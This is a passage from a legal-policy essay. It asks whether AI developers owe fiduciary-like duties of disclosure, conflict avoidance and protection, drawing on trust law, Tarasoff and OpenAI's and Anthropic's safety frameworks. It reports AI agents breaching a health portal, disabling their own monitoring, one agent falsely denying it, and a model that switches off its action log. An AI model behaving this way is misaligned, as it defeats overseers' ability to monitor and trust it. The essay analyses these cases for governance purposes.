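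Both states also require large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. A developer that skipped tests it had promised to run could be fined. These laws create a duty to inquire, but each developer largely writes its own version, so a company that promises less testing is required to do less.

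### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

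The dates don't show when OpenAI's staff understood what had happened. If they knew in June, then for about three months they didn't tell a government that an outsider had got into a health system, which would be a serious failure of candour. If they found the breach later, while searching old records, the more serious failure was that nobody had looked sooner. Data breach laws mostly require the organisation holding the data to tell the people affected, which is little help when that organisation doesn't know about the intruder.

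*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. No statute clearly required OpenAI to publish them, and under SB 53 any reports would have gone to a state office instead of to the public. But the public learned about most of the cases months after they happened, and only after the Hugging Face break-in had prompted questions.

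One disclosure that month closely resembles the hypothetical case. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing it. That denial seems to fit SB 53's deception category better than the three runs do. OpenAI told the public about the cases even though it could have argued about whether the denial showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

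California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has ruled on the state's allegations. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give the office details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

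The complaint also accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not. The alleged statements would be half-truths, which the law forbids even between parties dealing at arm's length. The state relies on its general unfair competition law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53 or any fiduciary duty. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

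OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the misbehaviour. It points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for disclosing such cases. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to. His reply, as reported in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), doesn't address the figure of 80.

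The gap between 80 and 19 doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding 61 incidents. One published case might cover several losses of control, and the company and the state may count differently. Some of the 80 may also have been trivial, such as an agent that reached a website it shouldn't have and did nothing there. Outsiders would need more details to tell which of these explanations is right.

If the allegation about subpoenas is true, it involves more than a failure to volunteer information, because the state had asked for it. A company at arm's length may contest a subpoena it thinks is too broad. A trustee has much less room to refuse a beneficiary who wants to see the accounts, and would ordinarily have to offer a complete list with any sensitive details removed.

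### Too much to read

A developer runs millions of tests, and many of them go slightly wrong. If it had to volunteer everything, the three runs could end up deep in a document too long for any hospital to read. But fiduciaries have to disclose only what is material, and courts have spent decades working out what that means.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered what a company should have told shareholders before a vote. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected a lower standard because managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

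In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court later weighed how likely uncertain events are against how serious they would be. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports of people losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The company argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. All nine justices disagreed, since doctors and regulators often act on evidence that isn't statistically significant. A developer couldn't dismiss three failures in 1,000 just because the number is small.

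Percentages alone don't decide the matter either. According to a footnote in *Canterbury*, courts had required doctors to mention a 1% chance of hearing loss, but not a 1 in 800,000 chance of a severe blood disease or a 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 chance of a perforated oesophagus. The three runs, at about 1 in 333, fall within that last range.

But a patient has an operation once, while a hospital would use the model all day. If it gave the model 200 tasks a day and the test rate held, the chance of at least one failure in the first week would be about 98%. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,600, it would be more than half. A hospital would want to know that before deciding whether to keep separate logs, which would be a small burden compared with losing track of which patients' treatment the model had moved.

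Whether a finding is material depends on the decision the recipient has to make. The hospital needs the failure rate, the test conditions and what it can do about the fault. A regulator deciding whether to allow the launch needs the logs. The patient can't do much with either, although she would want to know if the hospital ignored the warning. Google's training accident wouldn't matter to most hospitals, but it mattered a great deal to anyone who relied on models' written reasoning to catch cheating.

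The test still leaves difficult judgements. Three runs in a million that each produced a misspelt log entry are clearly trivial, and three in a thousand that disabled the log are not, but many findings will fall in between. A developer can publish a short list of material findings and send the rest to people whose job is to read them. The short list could describe the runs that disabled the log in two sentences: "In 3 of 1,000 routine tests, this model switched off the software that records its actions. We don't yet know why, so we recommend keeping your own logs on a system it cannot reach."

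## Conflicts of interest when developers assess their own models

At the developer that ran the 1,000 tests, the people who decide which findings go on the short list work for a company that earns more if it launches on time. Fiduciary law bars people in their position from acting where their own interest conflicts with their duty, even if they are honest and nobody loses anything by it.

### A market lease and a hotel lease

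The rule goes back to *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), an English case about a lease of a market's profits. A trustee held the lease for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused because he could not have enforced the terms against someone so young, and the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits he had earned since the renewal, without finding any fraud.

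The Lord Chancellor thought that if trustees could keep leases in these circumstances, they would seldom renew them for beneficiaries. The result looks harsh, since the child could not have had the lease anyway, and he admitted that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But a trustee who gains when a negotiation fails has a reason not to try very hard, and a judge can't measure how hard he tried. People can also be half-hearted when they test a model for danger. An engineer whose employer profits when she finds nothing may stop a little early without lying.

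Two centuries later, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied the rule to business partners in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), a case that Latsonas compared with OpenAI's Charter. Morton Meinhard had paid half the cost of converting a Manhattan hotel that Walter Salmon leased and managed. Salmon then secretly took a new lease that also covered the neighbouring plots. Judge Cardozo held that Meinhard was entitled to half of the new lease, with an adjustment to leave Salmon in control.

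Cardozo accepted that Salmon had very likely acted in good faith. He also refused to ask whether Meinhard would have won the lease if he had known about it, because a court can't calculate such chances. But he limited the rule. Salmon could probably have kept a lease on a building in another part of the city, because that offer would have been unrelated to managing the hotel.

The court split four to three. Judge Andrews, dissenting, agreed that the strict rule binds trustees and guardians, but thought that in looser relationships judges could examine the facts and require only honesty and fair dealing. The law doesn't recognise developers as trustees for the public, so a judge who followed Andrews would ask whether the managers had treated the three runs fairly, while one who followed Cardozo would ask why the managers were making the decision at all.

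### Three ways out

According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if he can. If he can't, he must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect his judgement, and if that is impossible, he must stop the conflicted activity. If the uncle owns shares in a company that the trust might invest in, he could sell them, let an independent adviser make the decision, or give up the trusteeship. A beneficiary who knows all the facts can also consent to the conflict, but the public can do this only through its governments.

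Lange thinks conflicts of interest are unusually hard to neutralise when a company designs an AI assistant to keep people talking, because the company may train the assistant on the same measure that earns it money. A financial adviser who earns commission also has a conflict, but her commission is separate from her advice. Tests for danger are closer to the adviser's case, because a company can give the scoring to people with no stake in the launch. The launch date can still affect which tests the company chooses and how it interprets the scores.

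### Who decides what counts as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", by which it means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these dangers needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

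| Decision | Who makes it | How a launch date could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Which dangers to track, and where the thresholds lie | OpenAI, whose internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | A higher threshold leaves more models below it |
| Which tests to run | OpenAI's staff, with outside testers if OpenAI thinks the launch warrants them | Staff may stop before the model shows all it can do |
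| Whether the model has crossed a threshold | The Safety Advisory Group | The group may resolve doubts in the model's favour |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | The chief executive or a delegate | The same person is responsible for revenue |
| Whether to overrule management | The board, through its safety committee | The directors need to hear about the problem first |

The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. The framework does guard against some wishful thinking, since staff should test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and treat the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

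The three runs would probably not cross any threshold, because OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards" as a research subject, not as one of its three tracked dangers. If the model had already reached High for cyberattacks, for example, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards still worked despite this behaviour. Otherwise the finding would have no fixed consequence, and people who want to launch the model would decide how much it mattered.

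Even honest staff can produce a biased result if they look harder at bad news than at good news. Suppose a model is over a threshold, and a test misses this one time in five. A single test would clear the model 20% of the time. But if the staff repeat the test whenever the model fails, up to three tries in all, and accept the first pass, they will clear it 49% of the time. This happens even though each test is fair and there may be a sensible reason for each repeat. Similarly, if 3 runs out of 1,000 are bad and managers ask whether those were artificial, they should ask the same about the 997 good ones.

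### Changing the rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the first. The new framework mainly covers released models, and covers internal ones only in some cases, when they might get around oversight. It omits the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It says OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and puts the company's lawyers in charge of updates.

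The criticism is only partly right. The newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than thousands of deaths, and adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of dangers. The older promise of outside testing was also weak, because it applied only when OpenAI thought a launch warranted it and when testing was "available and feasible". OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but the company has named the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so that document largely determines which of its promises California can enforce.

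OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, a clause that has drawn criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, and extra caution may achieve little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI would decide whether the conditions were met while it was losing customers to the rival.

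In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply its safety rules to Astra, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had never specified what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need. On 18 August it said that Astra might reach that level and that it would update the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had met the Critical threshold.

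OpenAI reached a conclusion that cost it money, which is evidence that a company can find its own model dangerous. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them. The new safeguards may be good, but a company that sets a standard after it knows which model has to meet it has a conflict of interest. The trustee in the market lease case had one too, even though he may have behaved well.

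Anthropic has made similar changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires stronger security for models that might help people make biological weapons. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under those requirements, the company narrowed them so that they no longer covered employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. A reasonable argument for this is that few companies of any kind can stop a determined insider, but Anthropic changed the requirements shortly before it had to meet them. In a third version of the policy, published in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing partly that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. The same version strengthened another check on the company's judgement by introducing regular risk reports and outside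 review of some of them.

### Whether interest distorts findings

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who had paid for them. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in every 100 other studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 manufacturer-funded ones would.

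The company-funded studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. The difference in results may come from choices made earlier or later, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. AI developers make the same kinds of choices about their own tests. But part of the difference could be innocent, because companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

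The review's finding on side effects is the most relevant to AI safety, but also the least certain. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on side effects, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be less likely to do so or almost three times as likely. The review is good evidence that company-funded studies overstate the benefits of their sponsors' products, but much weaker evidence that they understate the harms.

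There seems to be no comparable count for AI companies' safety tests. To make one, outsiders would have to repeat many of those tests on the same models, often with access only the company can give. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's July models had crossed a warning threshold is a single disagreement, about a judgement on which careful people can differ.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that companies could publish their best score and withhold the rest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best would typically score about two standard deviations above the average, which a single version would do only about 2% of the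 time. The site's operators disputed some of the findings, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta. The study looked at rankings of ability, not safety, but a company could select among safety test results in the same way.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That conclusion is too sweeping, given the decision on Astra and the launches that OpenAI's safety committee has delayed. A more defensible claim is that outsiders can rarely tell how a tension was resolved, because they seldom see the decisions that favour the company.

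### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's nonprofit, whose safety committee can halt a release, is supposed to provide some of the independence that the company's managers lack. But most of its directors also sit on the board of the public benefit corporation, which has investors to satisfy. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only director to sit solely on the nonprofit's board, and agreements with California and Delaware gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors then sat only on its board.

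The other nine have to switch between two sets of duties. They must take annual training on this from the corporation's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help its part-time directors oversee the corporation. It also quoted testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. That description omits the nonprofit's power to stop a launch.

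Some directors have other interests in OpenAI's growth. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website hostile to the company, says that Sam Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. They include the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. None of this shows that a director ever let a stake influence a safety decision, but the strict rule wouldn't require proof of that. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate makes the final decision to launch. A trustee with comparable stakes in the trust's suppliers would have to sell them, get consent or leave decisions that affected them to someone else.

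### Three researchers lose their jobs

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They replied a week later in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

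OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said it couldn't do its work without trusting its staff. According to Chan, it gave no further details. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

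Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying in good faith to help an outside evaluator, and a company has good reasons to protect information that would help hackers or competitors. Outsiders can't judge between the accounts without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed.

OpenAI had a conflict of interest because the researchers' work included helping an outsider examine the company, and OpenAI decided whether they had gone too far. Neither side's published account makes clear who investigated. If OpenAI's own managers did, people, including the researchers' former colleagues, had reason to doubt the decision even if it was correct. According to the letter, those colleagues had become afraid to speak. An independent investigator could have protected OpenAI's secrets and made the result easier to believe.

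### Could any developer meet the strict rule?

No company could meet the rule against conflicts of interest for its business as a whole. A developer that sells models has an interest in finding them safe, and even a charity that gave its models away would want them to succeed. In the market case, the trustee could have stepped aside and let the lease run out without making the child worse off, because the landlord had already refused to lease to the child. But if developers stopped testing their own models, the public would lose testing by the people who know most about them.

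Legislators seem to have accepted this conflict of interest. California's SB 53 tells developers to assess their own models, although everyone involved knows that they profit from the result. English courts generally allow a trustee to act despite a conflict that the trust's creator knowingly put him in, as when a mother makes her brother trustee of her shares in the family firm, knowing that he owns shares in it himself. He must still act in good faith. By the same reasoning, the public's representatives have allowed developers to do the testing. That permission doesn't obviously extend to setting the risk threshold, judging doubtful results or rewriting the rules without anyone else's agreement.

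A developer could meet the strict rule for some of these decisions. Its own engineers could run the 1,000 tests and report the results, and people with nothing to gain from the launch could then decide what the three failures meant. At OpenAI, a strict reading would leave such decisions to directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board and have no stake in the corporation or its business partners. Kolter and Christiano might qualify, but two part-time directors would need their own staff and a right to see the raw results. Outside auditors could also make these decisions if they had enough access.

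Developers can only disclose and manage the remaining conflicts, and disclosure alone is a poor remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the bias, but not enough. Similarly, a hospital manager who reads that a developer "has a commercial interest in this assessment" would not know how much to discount it.

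Rules that limit the developer's choices would help her more. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that researchers did not register publicly before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or change the question afterwards. A developer could file its safety tests and thresholds with a regulator before testing, and report every repeat. If it registered 1,000 runs of routine work, it would have to account for all 1,000. The managers could still argue that the three failures were artificial, but they would have to argue it to a regulator who had seen the numbers.

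## Does the duty stop at disclosure?

Suppose the developer tells the hospital and a regulator about the three runs, lets people with no stake in the launch interpret them, and then releases the unrepaired model on schedule. It has hidden nothing, but patients still bear whatever risk remains. The hospital can keep its own logs, while a small clinic may not even read the warning. The developer has done enough only if its duty is to inform people and not also to protect them.

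A trustee clearly owes protection. Suppose the uncle finds out that a fund manager is stealing the boy's £200,000. Every month the uncle sends the guardian an accurate account of how much has gone, but he leaves the rest where it is. He has been candid and has gained nothing from the theft, but he has still failed, because the mother gave him the power to move the money and he didn't use it.

English courts hold professional trustees to the same standard. Barclays Bank was trustee of nearly all the shares in a family property company, whose directors gambled on a development beside the Old Bailey in London. The bank never asked for enough information to see the danger. In 1980 a judge held it responsible for the loss because it could have used its votes to stop the directors.

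### Duties that forbid and duties that command

Lawyers disagree about whether failures like these breach a fiduciary duty or some other kind. The Australian judges who refused Julie Breen access to her medical records thought that fiduciary duties only forbid things, such as acting under a conflict of interest. English judges have often said the same, and one wrote in 1996 that a servant who loyally does his incompetent best isn't unfaithful. On this view, the uncle who watched the theft was careless but didn't breach a fiduciary duty.

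Whether loyalty only forbids certain conduct hardly matters to the boy, because trust law makes his uncle owe him both care and loyalty. The public has no trust deed to rely on. If loyalty only forbids, a developer's duty of loyalty to the public wouldn't by itself require it to repair a model. A duty to repair would have to come from ordinary negligence law, a statute or a promise.

Prohibitions still cover more than they seem to, because releasing a model is an act that a rule can forbid. A rule against launching a model for the company's benefit at other people's risk would keep it off the market until someone with no stake in the launch approved it. But managers could obey the rule by shelving the model without ever finding out what was wrong with it. The rule would also do little about copies that customers had already downloaded, because protecting people from those takes further action,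 which a prohibition doesn't require.

### What a developer holds

The uncle has a duty to protect a sum of money. A developer's findings aren't a good equivalent of that money, since the public probably doesn't own them and the company doesn't lose them by sharing them. Public safety is too broad to be the equivalent, because no company can protect people from floods or from its competitors' products.

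The developer does hold the model, which is the source of the danger, so its position is more like the dam owner's than the uncle's. The dam owner has to inspect the wall, repair it and lower the water if necessary. He doesn't have to build flood defences on other rivers or make the town richer, whereas the uncle should try to make the boy's money grow. A duty to control something dangerous that one owns is narrower than a trustee's duty, but it still requires action.

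### Tarasoff

The best-known case about whether a warning is enough began in August 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, his psychologist at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police asking for help getting Poddar committed. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior asked the police to return the letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered that nobody detain Poddar. No one warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October.

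That is her parents' account, which the judges had to accept when deciding whether the parents could sue. The Supreme Court of California ruled on the case twice. Its first decision, from December 1974, appears in FindLaw's *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. The judges held that the therapists had a duty to warn Tatiana, or people likely to tell her, even though she wasn't their patient. One reason was that the therapists had a professional relationship with the dangerous person. The other was that their bungled attempt to confine him may have driven him out of treatment, and someone who has added to a danger must warn the people it threatens.

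When the Supreme Court of California reheard *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* in 1976, it changed the therapist's duty. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning the potential victim, calling the police, or taking "whatever other steps are reasonably necessary".

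Under the first ruling, Moore could have met his duty with one telephone call to Tatiana's parents. Under the second, he had to work out what would keep her safe. A call might be enough, but if he couldn't reach her, or thought a warning would provoke Poddar, he would have to try something else. He might even protect her adequately without warning her. Seligman (1977), in *Untangling Tarasoff*, called the new duty more flexible, though it was also harder to be sure one had met it. The therapists had told the police, and the majority let the parents argue that this wasn't enough once Poddar was free again. Justice Mosk doubted that the law should require more than telling the police.

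Psychiatrists' organisations objected that therapists are bad at predicting violence and usually overpredict it. The majority replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a wrong prediction isn't in itself negligence. It also reasoned that the evidence required should depend on how severe the precaution is. California required proof beyond reasonable doubt to commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but a warning harms the patient far less than confinement does, so a therapist should warn on much weaker evidence.

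In 1985 California's legislature again narrowed therapists' duty to protect people. Under the new law, a therapist could discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police, according to the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012). Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) contains a later version that protects therapists who do this from being sued. California therefore still expects therapists to protect people, but they can satisfy the law by disclosure.

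Stopping at disclosure is sensible for therapists, who see an outpatient for perhaps an hour a week and can't supervise him the rest of the time. The police and the potential victim may be able to do more than the therapist can. An AI developer can do more than the people it warns, because it can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off, while a hospital using the model can only keep better logs or buy something else.

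The developer also has a weaker excuse for doing nothing than the therapists had. The court relied on their relationship with Poddar because the law doesn't usually make one person control another. But the judges started from the broader principle that people must take care towards anyone their own conduct foreseeably endangers, and a developer that releases a faulty model endangers people by its own conduct. Unlike Moore, who owed Poddar confidentiality, the developer owes the model none. This doesn't make the developer a fiduciary for the patient, just as *Tarasoff* didn't make Moore a fiduciary for Tatiana. So someone who rejects trusteeship entirely can still accept a duty to protect.

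### Delaying, restricting, stopping and asking

A developer that has to do more than warn people can choose between several steps.

| Step | What it would do after the three runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Give engineers time to find the cause before anyone relies on the model | Doesn't cover risks from using the model inside the company |
| Limit access | Confine the model to customers who can keep independent logs | Small clinics wait longest, and the model can still misbehave in tests |
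| Stop training | Keep a more capable successor from picking up the same habit | Very expensive for one uncertain finding |
| Ask the government | Give the decision to people whom voters can remove | Officials may be slow, or lack the power to decide |

The *Tarasoff* judges matched precautions to the evidence, and the same approach works here. Three failures in 1,000 easily justify a separate log and a few weeks' delay, but they don't by themselves justify stopping all training unless the model is so good at hacking that one unmonitored run could do great damage.

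### What companies have done

The most formal restraint on record comes from OpenAI's safety committee. Zico Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice requested a delay. He also said it had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a launch, but it doesn't show whether the committee has ever stopped one that managers badly wanted.

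OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are better documented. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

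Astra led OpenAI to impose further restrictions. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and that it was pausing any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met them continued. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when the new requirements were in place. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

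In Astra's case, OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that the model did harm, but it paused reinforcement learning only after its agents had attacked another company. It also judged its own safeguards, although it published some of the evidence. In the company's own tests of its repair, which were modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without production safeguards, targeted the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

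One of OpenAI's new rules is a good model of a duty to act. When the company's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff who had linked suspicious activity to a test let the activity continue.

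Restricted release is more common than pausing. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Anthropic executive Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative". In November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to its announcement, anyone could use Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Mythos 5.2.

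Restricting customers protects the public against criminals who would use the model, but not against a model that acts of its own accord, as Mythos 5 did in the British hacking exercise. The three runs are the second kind of problem, so a shorter customer list would help only if the remaining customers could watch the model closely.

### What current policies promise about pausing

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind always had an escape clause. Under the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" created by a reckless competitor. The second version extended this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

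In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the latter on its own. Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom every company has anyway.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Anthropic has replaced the old promise with risk reports, in which it also gives its reasons for going ahead. The California court replaced a duty to warn with a duty to protect, and Anthropic has moved some way in the opposite direction, from protecting towards warning. Williams and Freund worry that a report admitting to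 unacceptable risk while defending the release won't alarm people the way a pause would.

They nevertheless came to prefer the new policy because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a reason to deny that the model has crossed it. This is a serious argument against promises whose terms the company itself applies, but a weaker one against pausing rules that someone else applies. It counts against OpenAI's rule about halting at the Critical threshold, although OpenAI did admit that Astra had crossed that threshold.

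### If rivals carry on

The strongest objection to any duty to stop is that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise.

Suppose, for illustration, that five companies are each building a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9%. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 3.9%, which is about a fifth lower. But suppose its customers and engineers move to a rival, which then hurries. If the rival's risk doubles to 2%, the total is back at about 4.9%. If it triples, the total is about 5.9%, higher than if the company had continued.

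The objection therefore depends on the factual claim that a pause would add more danger from competitors than it removes. That may be true of a long pause by a leading company. Anthropic says the situation it fears hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The claim is less plausible for short delays. OpenAI paused for two weeks in July and August, and by 1 September it was getting ready to release Astra.

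The objection is weaker still for the three runs, because a rival's launch won't stop this developer's model from turning off its monitoring. The hospital might buy the rival's product during the delay, and that product might have the same fault. But if the developer has explained its finding, the hospital will know what to ask the rival.

A company that wants to carry on is also a poor judge of whether stopping would be futile. In the market lease case, the trustee lost the lease even though the child could never have had it. Anthropic may be right about the race, but it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

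### Promises that depend on other people

A company can answer the objection by promising to stop if others do. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply only when it can be confident that other developers are meeting the same standards. It went further in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that design their successors. heise online's *Skynet scenario* reports that the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if systems existed to verify that other leading developers were doing so too. Anthropic thought this would take agreement between several well-funded laboratories in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

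If every company waits for verification that nobody has built, they can all keep such promises without anyone slowing down. The starting point matters too. Under its old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and relax them if its rivals didn't match them. Williams and Freund explain that it now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The old policy protects the public better when nobody knows what the rivals are doing.

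OpenAI's Charter makes a more unusual conditional promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. The usual objection that stopping lets rivals get ahead doesn't apply, because a rival's progress is the reason for stopping.

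But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and the Charter's promise applies only when a rival is ahead. Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A company that believes it will build AGI first can keep this promise without doing anything. The Charter doesn't say what OpenAI should do if it is ahead and its own model is unsafe.

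### Asking for directions

Trustees who are genuinely unsure what to do can ask a court for directions, which is a better option than promising to agree with one another. In England, a judge can approve a momentous decision that a trustee has made, or make the decision instead if the trustee has a conflict of interest. The trustee must give the judge all the relevant facts and look after the property while waiting.

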